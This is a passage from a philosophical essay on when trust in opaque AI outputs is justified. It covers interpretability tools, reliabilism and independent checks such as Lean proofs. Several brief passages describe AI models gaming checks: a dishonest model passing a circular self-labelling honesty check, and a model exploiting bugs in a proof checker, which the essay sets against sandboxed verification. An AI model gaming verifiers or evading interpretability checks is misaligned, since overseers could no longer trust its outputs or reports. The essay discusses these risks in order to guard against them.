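Another test needs no answer key. It works like deleting a hint to check a self-report: if LIME attributes a flag to a ruler, a researcher covers the ruler and runs A again. This can expose a wrong explanation even if nobody knows how P or A works. (The covering can mislead too, if A reacts to the grey patch itself.)

Claims about internal workings are harder to settle this way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or". Given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the network outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

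The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different matches to the neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of such matches rose from 8 to 3,700. The median fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, up to four.

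These are toy networks, and large models may allow fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show that it does. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

Some philosophers don't think there has to be one right account of a network. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain, and propose judging accounts of a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But descriptions of organs and cells are compatible, whereas Méloux and colleagues chose to compare conflicting accounts that answer the same question at the same level.

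Whether a conflict between two accounts of a model matters depends on what someone wants to justify. If both accounts attribute the flag to the mole's border but differ on which neurons detect it, they support the flag equally. If one attributes the flag to the border and the other to the ruler in the photo, covering each in turn may show which is right. Justifying trust in the model's behaviour on new inputs is much harder, because two accounts that fit every test so far may predict different behaviour on those inputs.

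### Agreement between tools

If two tools work differently and give the same explanation, that is some evidence that both are right. But their explanations often differ. Fleisher cites research showing that LIME and SHAP, another tool that ranks input features by importance, can identify different features as the main reason for the same output.

Even a single tool can give different results on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of a Llama model with the same data, changing only their random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. They conclude that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up a model's activity but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of what the model uses. So if one autoencoder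 finds no feature for deception, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed unreadable, each responding to several unrelated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that some neuron-based descriptions can be interpreted after all. They found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons from one type of layer as with autoencoder features, and they used these neurons to trace circuits.

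If neurons are readable, researchers can drop the autoencoder and have one fewer tool to check. But somebody still has to work out what each neuron does, and a large model has too many neurons for people to do this by hand.

### When language models do the labelling

Researchers therefore give much of this work to language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used a typical procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They collected passages in which a feature was strongly active and asked a Llama model to describe what the passages had in common. To score the description, they gave it to the same model along with passages in which certain words were marked. The feature had been active on the marked words in only some of these passages, and the model had to identify which ones.

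This procedure isn't circular in the way Roxanne's check was, because the right answers come from measurements of the feature. A label such as "names of rivers" will score badly if the feature responds to dates. But a good score may be weaker evidence than it seems. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, which erased everything the models had learned, and then applied the procedure. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features scored about as well as those of trained models.

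A likely reason is that a random network still passes on some of the structure of its input. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing about rivers, so the label can be correct without showing anything about what training produced. The random network is a control, like the scrambled labels in the experiment on self-reports.

Another measure, the range of words each feature responds to, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. So the tools can detect learning, but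 the usual score doesn't reliably show when they have.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem with the autoencoders themselves. They fixed part of an autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest on activations from a real language model. These versions scored 0.87 on how well their features could be labelled, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether changing a feature changes the intended fact and leaves others alone, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The partly random versions had still learned something, so this doesn't show that ordinary features are meaningless. But if both versions usually score well, a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is hardly any evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own features.

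A model that scores its own labels may also miss its own mistakes. Suppose 90% of a model's labels are correct, and an independent checker passes 95% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. A label that passes then has about a 98% chance of being correct. If the checker shares the labeller's misunderstandings, it may pass 95% of the wrong labels as well, and the chance stays at 90%. For example, a model might label a feature "medical terms" and take that to include the names of vitamins and diets. When the same model scores the label, it interprets the words the same way and gets the answers right, but a human reader would misunderstand the label.

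The check becomes circular if trust in the checker depends entirely on the model whose labels are in doubt. This could happen if a model labelled its own features, a copy judged the labels plausible without measurements, and developers then cited the labels as proof that the model was honest. A dishonest model could pass this check as easily as an honest one. It would help to measure when each feature is active, use a scorer that doesn't share the model's training, or have a person check a random sample of the labels.

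### If testing is enough for the tool

Tests like these can stop the regress because they can justify trust in P without making P transparent. But they also create a dilemma for defenders of transparency. If a good test record is enough to justify trust in P, it should be enough for A, and S doesn't need P. If it isn't enough, P has to be transparent too, and the regress starts again.

The best reply is that a good enough record could justify trust in A, but P may have an easier task and a better record. Checking the mole classifier's claim about a patient takes a biopsy, but anyone at the clinic can test LIME's explanation of the classifier by running the classifier again. A nurse can cover the ruler in this patient's photograph and see within seconds whether the flag disappears. This tests P on the case she cares about, whereas A's record comes from other patients, perhaps at another hospital.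 P's advantage is greater when we find out late or never whether A was right, as with a prediction of what would happen to a patient without treatment.

P can be useful even if it is less reliable than A, because it provides different information. A's record shows how often its flags are true. P may show that a ruler triggered this particular flag.

This reply works best for claims about which part of an input mattered. It is weaker for claims about internal features, where P's task may be harder than A's. A mole classifier chooses between a few answers, and biopsies can show which was right. A sparse autoencoder has to find thousands of patterns in a real language model, with no known correct answers to check them against.

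Durán and Jongsma later propose that transparency, combined with other evidence, can be one indicator that an algorithm is reliable. P can serve as an indicator only if we have some reason to believe what it shows about A, so their proposal also requires the regress to stop, most plausibly at a tool that somebody has tested.

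## Can reliability justify an output without transparency?

A clinic can find out how often a mole classifier's flags are right by comparing them with biopsies, even if nobody knows how the classifier works. Reliabilists hold that a high enough rate of true outputs can justify believing a flag. Critics ask how anyone could establish that rate for the cases that matter, and whether doing so requires some knowledge of how the system works.

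### Goldman's theory

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the standard version, process reliabilism, in 1979. As Beddor presents it, Goldman noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs and mostly lead to truth. He proposed that the difference in reliability explains the difference in justification. A process is reliable if it produces a high ratio of true to false beliefs in some relevant range of situations. Goldman gave no exact ratio because the everyday idea of justification is vague.

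The results of some processes depend on the beliefs they start from. Goldman called such a process conditionally reliable if true inputs usually lead to true outputs. The hospital's fever program is reliable in a similar way, since entering a temperature in Fahrenheit makes its result unreliable.

BonJour objected in 1980 that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief. In his example, Norman has clairvoyant hunches that are always right, but he has never checked them and has no evidence that he is clairvoyant. One day he has a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it. A reliable process produced this belief, yet BonJour finds it irrational. A doctor who followed an anonymous phone app that happened to diagnose moles very well would be in much the same position.

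Goldman replied that Norman has evidence against his belief. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now that his hunches turned out to be right. The doctor may have a similar defeater if she knows that most untested apps are poor. But Beddor points out that reliabilists then need a theory of defeaters, and that Goldman's has trouble with some cases. On Goldman's account, a belief is defeated if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led her to give it up. Suppose a museum visitor sees a red sculpture, and a member of staff tells her it is a white one under red lights. The curator then explains that the member of staff has confused two exhibits. The visitor's belief that the sculpture is red should now be justified again. But believing the staff is still a generally reliable process, and it would still have led her to give up the belief,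 so on Goldman's account it stays defeated.

### Durán's version for algorithms

Durán and Nico Formanek worked out an early form of computational reliabilism, for computer simulations, in *Grounds for trust* (2019). Durán has since extended it to machine learning. On the newer definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. Such a system produces true outputs most of the time, and it includes the people and practices around the code. For the system to be reliable, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the algorithm in line with a range of reliability indicators.

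Durán uses "reliability" to mean a propensity, which is what the system would do across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that never come up. A system's record is only evidence of this propensity, and a record of three cases is very little evidence. A classifier that has judged three moles correctly has a perfect record, but someone tossing a coin would match it one time in eight.

The definition combines a claim about what reliability is with a claim about how people achieve it. But a careless team might happen to build a network that is nearly always right, which would be reliable judged by its outputs but not by its indicators. It therefore seems better to treat indicators as evidence of reliability than as part of what reliability is. Durán allows for this by not taking a strong metaphysical position on how indicators confer reliability.

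Durán sorts the indicators of reliability into three types and compares them with the reasons for trusting a microscope. The microscope's makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and a community of scientists can judge what those users report.

**Technical performance** covers error rates, data handling, design choices and testing. For instance, a hospital can check a program that predicts the course of a disease against the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. Failures are also informative, as with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Durán points to inadequate testing, cryptic error messages that operators had not learned to interpret, and the lack of a backup safety mechanism.

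**Scientific practice** covers the accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge that go into a system. Durán compares BenevolentAI, the system that identified baricitinib for COVID-19, with an imaginary version that only analyses data and contains no biological models. If that version suggested a drug, researchers would not be justified in believing it until they had related the suggestion to what they knew about the disease and run clinical trials. Building in a concept also involves choosing how to define it. A program might define health by statistical norms for the human body, but a community that considers blood transfusions harmful would count anyone who has had one as unhealthy.

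**Community scrutiny**, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, covers debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by other people. After BenevolentAI's suggestion, other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses such as herpes, which is especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team largely agreed, and research on the drug continued. The debate helped establish which patients the suggestion was good for.

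### Why the face classifier fails

Durán holds that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient to justify an output. The main example is Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" faces, which was accurate but not based on any theory of crime. Durán adds that no scientific debate followed the findings, but Wu and Zhang published a reply to their many critics. It would be more accurate to say that the classifier received community scrutiny and did badly.

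The verdict is right, but a reliabilist needs a different reason for it. A missing theory matters to reliability only if it makes false outputs more likely. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that people tested for acids with litmus for centuries before they knew about pH, and that astronomers used telescopes before anyone could explain how lenses bend light. On a reliabilist view, those people could be justified in trusting their instruments without a theory of how they worked.

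A technical check using photographs from a single source could have exposed the classifier's weakness, and Durán's list of technical indicators includes the use of data unlike the training data. So a computational reliabilist can reject the classifier without needing a theory of crime.

Theory is also needed to tell which outputs are true, because criminality has no independent sign like the sour taste of an acid.

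### Why a good record may not be enough

Duede argues that past success alone cannot establish that a neural network is reliable. The record of neural networks in general doesn't show that a particular one is reliable, because nobody sees the many failed attempts to train one, and one network's success is weak evidence of another's. A particular network's score on test data is better evidence, but developers usually draw that data from the same source as the training data.

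Different networks can get the same test score and then behave very differently in use, a problem known as underspecification. Suppose two mole classifiers each get 95% of the test photographs right, but one relies on irregular borders and the other on the rulers that doctors placed beside suspicious moles. At a clinic where nurses use rulers at random, the first may still do well while the second fails, and nobody could have predicted this from their scores alone.

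A classifier's reliability on individual rare conditions is also hard to measure. If 2,000 skin conditions each affected one patient in 100,000, together they would affect 2% of patients. A random test on 3,000 patients would include about 60 patients with one of these conditions, enough to estimate how often the classifier fails on rare conditions overall but far too few to show which conditions it fails on.

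Duede concludes that scientists need something besides test scores to justify relying on neural networks. Duede does not conclude that the networks are unreliable, or that relying on them can't be justified. Scientists trust a Geiger counter because radiation causes an electrical charge in its tube whenever the conditions are right, and they trust a simulation because they know the mathematical principles it applies. Duede argues that neither kind of trust carries over to a neural network. A camera links the mole to the pixels, but the step from the pixels to "malignant" follows a learned rule that nobody can state. Trust in experts doesn't carry over either, because it depends on their having good reasons for their claims. Duede therefore thinks trust in neural networks needs a new kind of justification.

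Durán can reply that computational reliabilism never relied on test scores alone. The clinic can also add to the record by checking a few hundred flags against biopsies. It would then discover that one of the two classifiers performs badly there, without looking inside either. But that check covers only the conditions the clinic has met so far. If the nurses plan to change how they take photographs next year, a clinic that knows a classifier relies on rulers can foresee that the change might affect its accuracy, which it could not learn from last year's biopsies.

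### Which cases count?

Every belief belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different rate of truth. Beddor describes a woman who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. She has used perception, vision, vision in good light, and vision on a Tuesday afternoon. Reliabilists have to say which of these processes matters for justification, and philosophers call this the generality problem. One answer is to use whichever description ordinary people find natural. That may work for eyesight, but people have no everyday names for the processes inside a neural network.

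The reliability of the clinic's mole classifier depends on which class of flags is counted. Half of all its flags were correct, compared with 80% of those traced to an irregular border and 20% of those traced to a ruler. Until a doctor sees the trace for a particular flag, she could defend any of these figures as the reliability of the process behind it. Transparency is therefore useful even to a reliabilist, because it can show which part of the record applies. Its usefulness is limited, though, because a more narrowly defined class contains fewer past cases.

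Place matters as well. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one setting and not in another, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had a reputation for success in the United States, though reporters found that many of the claims made for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. (Disagreement with local doctors isn't proof of error, since the doctors could be wrong.)

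Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the whole process that ends in a person's belief has to be reliable, so the description of that process should also include the user. In their example, a rescue robot draws a radiation map for a police officer, who might be exploring a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it can mislead in a room contaminated in some other way, and gamma rays can hide alpha and beta rays. An officer who knows these limits will form fewer false beliefs from the same map than one who doesn't.

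### Rare but grave errors

Humphreys raised a different objection in a recorded talk in 2020, which Durán describes and answers. A system that is almost always right can still make what Humphreys calls "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Suppose forensic software has correctly identified thousands of suspects and then names an innocent person. The error hardly changes the software's success rate, but Humphreys holds that it is reason enough to stop calling the software reliable.

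A long record without errors is weaker protection against such cases than it may seem. Suppose testers try a system on 3,000 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only error rates above about 0.1%, and the system could still make up to about 1,000 errors in a million uses. To lower the limit to one error in a million, they would need about three million tests without an error, and the test cases would still have to resemble the later ones.

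Durán concedes that Humphreys has found a real problem, and proposes conditions under which people may keep, suspend or revise their trust after a grave error, depending on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | Durán's response |
|---|---|---|
| A random fault in one run | A number overflows once | Run the system again, and suspect a lasting fault only if the error recurs |
| Conditions changed | People wear masks in front of a face recognition system | Suspend trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system |
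| People relied on a wrong indicator | Accuracy alone supported the "criminal" face classifier | Adopt a better indicator when one becomes available |
| An indicator was missing | NarxCare, a drug-risk program, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Let the relevant community investigate and, if necessary, overrule the earlier assessment |

Running a system again isn't always possible. A reviewer pointed out that nobody could repeat the Ariane 5 launch, and Durán replied that the rocket's failure was a case of wrong indicators. Repetition also reveals only a narrow kind of fault, because a network that calculates the same answer every time will repeat its mistake. Most of its errors will therefore count as systematic.

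The last response risks excusing every error. Durán says that NarxCare was reliable for all cases except the woman's, and that BenevolentAI remains reliable if we exclude patients with poor immunity. But if people redraw the range of cases after each error to exclude it, no error can count against the system, which would make this another of Titelbaum's no-lose investigations. An exception is fair if users can recognise in advance which cases it covers, and if the system then does well on new cases outside the exception.

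Durán also suspects Humphreys of asking for more certainty than any theory can offer. Whether that is fair depends on what makes an error grave. Some errors are grave because they do harm. Schmidt and Blatt think that higher stakes raise how often a process must yield truths to count as reliable. In their comparison, someone remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays. Her memory may be reliable enough if a mistake would mean a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Other philosophers hold that the stakes affect only whether she may act on her belief, not whether it is justified.

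Other errors are grave because of what they reveal about how the model works. Suppose that, after a long good record, a clinic is 99% sure that its classifier responds to skin and not to rulers. The classifier then flags a photograph of a ruler on an empty table as cancer. If a classifier that responds to skin would do this once in 1,000 times, and one that responds to rulers would do it nearly always, the odds that the clinic's classifier responds to skin fall from 99 to 1 in favour to about 10 to 1 against. The good record can't outweigh this, because either kind of classifier could have produced it. Humphreys is right about errors like these, even if they harm nobody.

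### Does the inside come back?

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three challenges for the theory: explaining how warrant passes from the indicators to the outputs, doing without the internal features of a system, and dealing with opacity about errors.

The Ariane 5 software illustrates the difficulty about warrant, since its success in Ariane 4 did not carry over. An indicator, like a trace, supports an output only with a further premise, which for an indicator is that systems that have it tend to be reliable. Suppose a regulator has tested 100 diagnostic programs and found that half are reliable. If 45 of the reliable programs and 30 of the unreliable ones had good expert reviews, a good review raises the probability that a program is reliable from 50% to only 60%. If 45 of the reliable programs and 5 of the unreliable ones had passed a trial at a second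 hospital, passing raises that probability to 90%.

Durán admits that the theory doesn't yet include a way to weigh indicators or resolve conflicts between them. Some may carry little weight. For example, Durán suggests that successful programming practices tend to survive and counts ease of implementation as a form of success, but a program that is easy to implement can still be wrong.

The indicator concerned with scientific practice is hard to apply to a model's internal features. BenevolentAI's builders put known relations between genes, diseases and drugs into the system, so they can say which scientific knowledge it contains. The developers of a mole classifier choose the photographs, labels and design, but training sets the weights, and nobody puts in the concept of an irregular border. Even if excellent dermatologists supplied the labels, the network may have learned to classify moles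 by whether the photograph includes a ruler.

To find out what the network learned, somebody has to trace the computation or cover parts of the photographs and see what changes. Covering a ruler doesn't require looking inside the network, but it is meant to reveal the rule the network follows, and Creel calls knowledge of that rule functional transparency. For a trained network, this indicator is easy to check but weak evidence if it concerns only the developers' choices. If it concerns the concepts the network uses, checking it requires some of the transparency that Durán says computational reliabilism doesn't depend on.

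Durán can accept this without giving up the theory, because he and Jongsma have already proposed that transparency could be one indicator among others. But accepting it would greatly narrow the disagreement with Creel. Both would look inside a system when that helps show whether its outputs are true, and the remaining question is when looking inside is necessary.

Opacity about errors also affects Durán's answer to Humphreys, because people need to know what went wrong to choose among the four responses in the table. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when deep learning fails, users can't tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a changed environment. Users who can't tell don't know whether to run the system again, suspend their trust or look for a better indicator.

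Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliabilism still needs some transparency. Quoting Alvarado, they argue that people who certify a system need some idea "of the sources and the nature of possible errors". They want developers to supply a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts, how they interact, what problems the developers expect and how they have addressed them. This is far less than a trace of every output, and it might be enough for a certifier to decide which tests to run.

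### Does reliabilism escape the circle?

The fuel gauge example was an objection to reliabilism, and it still applies under Durán's definition. A doctor with a reliable mole classifier could use the classifier's own flags to confirm its track record, as Roxanne did with her gauge, without checking any biopsy results.

A reliabilist could rule this out by requiring that a check count as an indicator only if the system could have failed it. Comparing flags with biopsies meets this requirement. A history of successful use meets it only if someone judged the successes independently. A hospital that calls a program successful because its doctors follow the program's advice has measured only the doctors' compliance. A reliabilist could adopt this rule without abandoning reliabilism, since Bondy designed the case against circular arguments to be acceptable to reliabilists.

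Beddor describes a less demanding answer, close to Alston's defence of perception, on which people are justified in believing that their eyesight is reliable if their way of judging it is itself reliable. A hospital could say the same about its classifier, but that would not help a patient who asked why she should trust the result, because she wants evidence that the classifier is reliable.

Schmidt and Blatt think computational reliabilism must provide such evidence to guide what people do, and they read Durán and Formanek as already requiring reasons for calling a process reliable. On this reading, a doctor who trusts an anonymous app cannot rely on it responsibly, however good it is. Few patients or doctors could test a classifier themselves, so their reasons will usually depend on someone else's tests. Schmidt and Blatt would assign this testing to certifying institutions that follow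 recognised standards and are open to public criticism. These institutions would examine how people use a system as well as how well it performs.

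## Does the model matter when its output can be checked independently?

Once a biopsy has shown that a mole is malignant, it hardly matters why the classifier flagged it. Many scientists use AI in the same way, taking a suggestion from a model and then confirming it by other means.

### Suggesting a hypothesis and proving it

Duede argues that a network's opacity is harmless if its output only helps scientists choose a hypothesis, which they then justify without appealing to the network. The argument uses Reichenbach's distinction, later taken up by Karl Popper, between the contexts of discovery and justification.

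Duede's main example comes from knot theory. A knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it by quantities that bending the loop without cutting it does not change. Some of these are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, measured in a special way. Others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know exactly how.

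In work published in 2021, a team trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection to find. The team then measured how much a small change in each quantity would change the network's error, averaged over the training knots. The three quantities that stood out were the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and another number, λ. Both μ and λ describe the geometry close to the knot.

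The mathematicians did the next part themselves. They combined the three quantities into a new one, the "natural slope", which is the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured a relation between the slope and the signature. When they constructed unusual knots to test the conjecture, some of them violated it. They revised it and proved this theorem for every hyperbolic knot, the kind whose surrounding space has the special geometry:

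|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

Here c is a fixed constant, and the injectivity radius measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. If λ were 8 and μ were 1 + i, the slope would be 4, so the signature would have to be close to 2, within a margin that grows with the volume and shrinks as the injectivity radius increases.

The proof doesn't mention the network, so the theorem would still be true if the network had scored 78% because of a programming error. Duede considers the objection that measuring the influence of each quantity made the network partly transparent. Duede replies that the measurement examined only the inputs, whose meaning everyone already knew, and that the team could have found the same three quantities more slowly by trying different combinations of inputs. In any case, the proof doesn't depend on the measurement.

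In Duede's second case, seismologists wanted to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance, while a neural network reached 0.85. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. Duede argues that the revised theory is justified because it fits physical principles, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old one. This justification is weaker than a proof. The theory's success with the past earthquakes the network learned from would not be fully independent evidence for it, but success with later ones would be.

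Even a conclusive check, such as a proof or a biopsy, can expose only a model's bad suggestions, not the good ones it failed to make. If a clinic biopsies only the moles its classifier flags, nobody finds out about the cancers the classifier missed. If a network had pointed mathematicians to the wrong three quantities, they might have missed the theorem and never known. Opacity can therefore harm a search without weakening the justification for anything the search finds.

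### A proof that a computer can check

Some of the results that AI systems have found are short enough to check by hand. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with an AI model called Fable. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using polynomials. Each rule has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a given point. The conjecture was that a rule is always reversible if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Alpöge's rule, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

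- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a formula whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The formula turns both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) into (0, 2, 0), so it can't be reversed. Anyone who does the arithmetic has the same reason to believe this, whether the formula came from a model, a mathematician or a lucky guess.

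Most new proofs are too long to check this way. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exceptions to it. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Two spaces match continuously if one can be stretched into the other without tearing, and smoothly if the stretching also leaves no creases. OpenAI's release included a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes a build report in which Lean accepted the central theorem.

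A Lean proof starts with a formal statement of the theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a language model or a professor wrote the proof.

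A strong enough check makes the reliability of a proof's author almost irrelevant. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's proofs is correct. If a human referee accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, a proof she accepts has only about a 2% chance of being correct. If a checker instead accepts every correct proof and only one in a billion wrong ones, a proof it accepts has about a 99.9999% chance of being correct. Even if only one in 100,000 of the model's proofs were correct, that chance would fall only to about 99.99%.

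The model can still affect how strict the check needs to be. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. A model that keeps trying until Lean accepts something might find a flaw in Lean instead of a proof. For these proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the proof in isolation, so that the proof can't tamper with the check, and then confirms that it proves that statement. It can also run a second checker, written independently by other programmers in a different language. These checks don't require knowing how the model found the proof.

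### What a person still has to confirm

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's standard mathematics library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero. This convention is convenient and causes no contradiction, but Lean will therefore accept a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0. The proof is valid, but someone who took it as a result about ordinary division would be wrong.

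For the Poincaré result, a person has to confirm that the Lean definitions of a smooth space, a sphere and the two kinds of matching are the usual ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) begins with whether the formal statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden extra assumptions. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, recommends separate checks for whether a proof is genuine, whether its statement matches the intended problem and whether the problem is vacuous. A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its assumptions, so it is true but applies to no real case. Reading a statement and its definitions carefully takes expertise, but it is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

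A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the argument in the paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but those factors give −1. They asked a chatbot to translate the bad proof into Lean. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, although the original proof was still wrong.

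They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which showed that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. In one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, but not the one in the paper.

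IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reports that the Lean proof in the Poincaré release takes a different route from the papers and establishes only that a counterexample exists. The papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples, depend on the written arguments. A mathematician who needs only the fact that the conjecture is false can therefore rely on the Lean proof, but one who wants to reuse a step from the papers has to check that step.

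### Outputs that people use before testing them

Scientists can't always wait for a model's output to be checked. A forecast is useful only before the weather arrives, and a biologist may use a predicted protein structure because determining it by experiment would take too long. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) challenges the view that AI's errors matter little because later tests will catch them, on the grounds that discovery and justification are often intertwined. Scientists decide which suggestions to pursue partly by judging how reliable the source is, drawing on theory and past tests.

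Rathkopf attributes to Duede the claim that AI is fundamentally a tool for discovery, but Duede's paper makes the more cautious claim that scientists can use opaque networks this way. It names protein structure prediction as a case where they treat the outputs as findings. Duede thinks that, for now, only transparency could justify such findings. Rathkopf, who builds on computational reliabilism, thinks a reliable workflow can justify them even if the model inside it is opaque and keeps making mistakes.

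Rathkopf is concerned with hallucinations, which are unintended misrepresentations that a model introduces rather than copies from its data. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules by starting with random noise and removing it in steps until a structure remains. Many proteins have disordered regions, which are loose and keep changing shape, and the model sometimes gives these regions a compact fold that doesn't exist.

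DeepMind used what biologists knew about disordered regions to reduce the problem. It added training examples from an older model that draws such regions as extended loops. This made invented folds much less common but did not eliminate them, so the workflow also checks the model's candidate structures for errors. A ranking procedure penalises candidates with overlapping atoms and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, as disordered regions usually are. It also uses a part of the network that estimates how far each candidate is from the real structure. The same part of the network gives each neighbourhood of atoms in the top-ranked structure a confidence score, so biologists can avoid relying on doubtful regions.

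Relying on the confidence scores isn't circular, even though they come from the network whose output is in doubt, because DeepMind ran a test that the scores could have failed. It trained the part of the network that produces the scores on experimentally determined structures, then checked whether low scores picked out disordered regions in proteins that the structure-generating part had not trained on.

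A filter like this can make a workflow more reliable than its model. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 regions and gets 900 right. If the confidence scores flag 80 of the 100 wrong predictions and 45 of the right ones, 855 of the remaining 875 are right. A biologist who uses only the unflagged predictions is right almost 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the model, but she sets aside 45 correct predictions.

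### Diluting errors in a weather forecast

Rathkopf's other case, a weather model called SEEDS, doesn't discard suspect outputs. Small differences in today's weather can grow into large ones within days, so forecasters usually run a set of simulations, called an ensemble, from slightly different starting points. Conventional simulations take a lot of computing, so SEEDS starts from a few of them and uses a neural network to generate many more forecasts. A typical ensemble has 512 forecasts.

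Any one of these forecasts might be physically impossible. Warm air is less dense than cold air, for example, so the temperature of a layer of air constrains how quickly pressure falls with height. A generated forecast might combine a temperature and a pressure that are each plausible but could not occur together. SEEDS's developers ran some checks for such inconsistencies but could not rule them out, because there are too many possible ones to test for each.

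A few impossible forecasts make little difference to most predictions. Suppose 10 of the ensemble's 512 forecasts are faulty and all wrongly show rain, while 150 of the other 502 also show rain. The estimated chance of rain is then 31% instead of 30%. Rathkopf notes that this holds only if the faults are not too common or too correlated. If 100 forecasts shared the fault, and 30% of the rest showed rain, the estimate would be about 44%.

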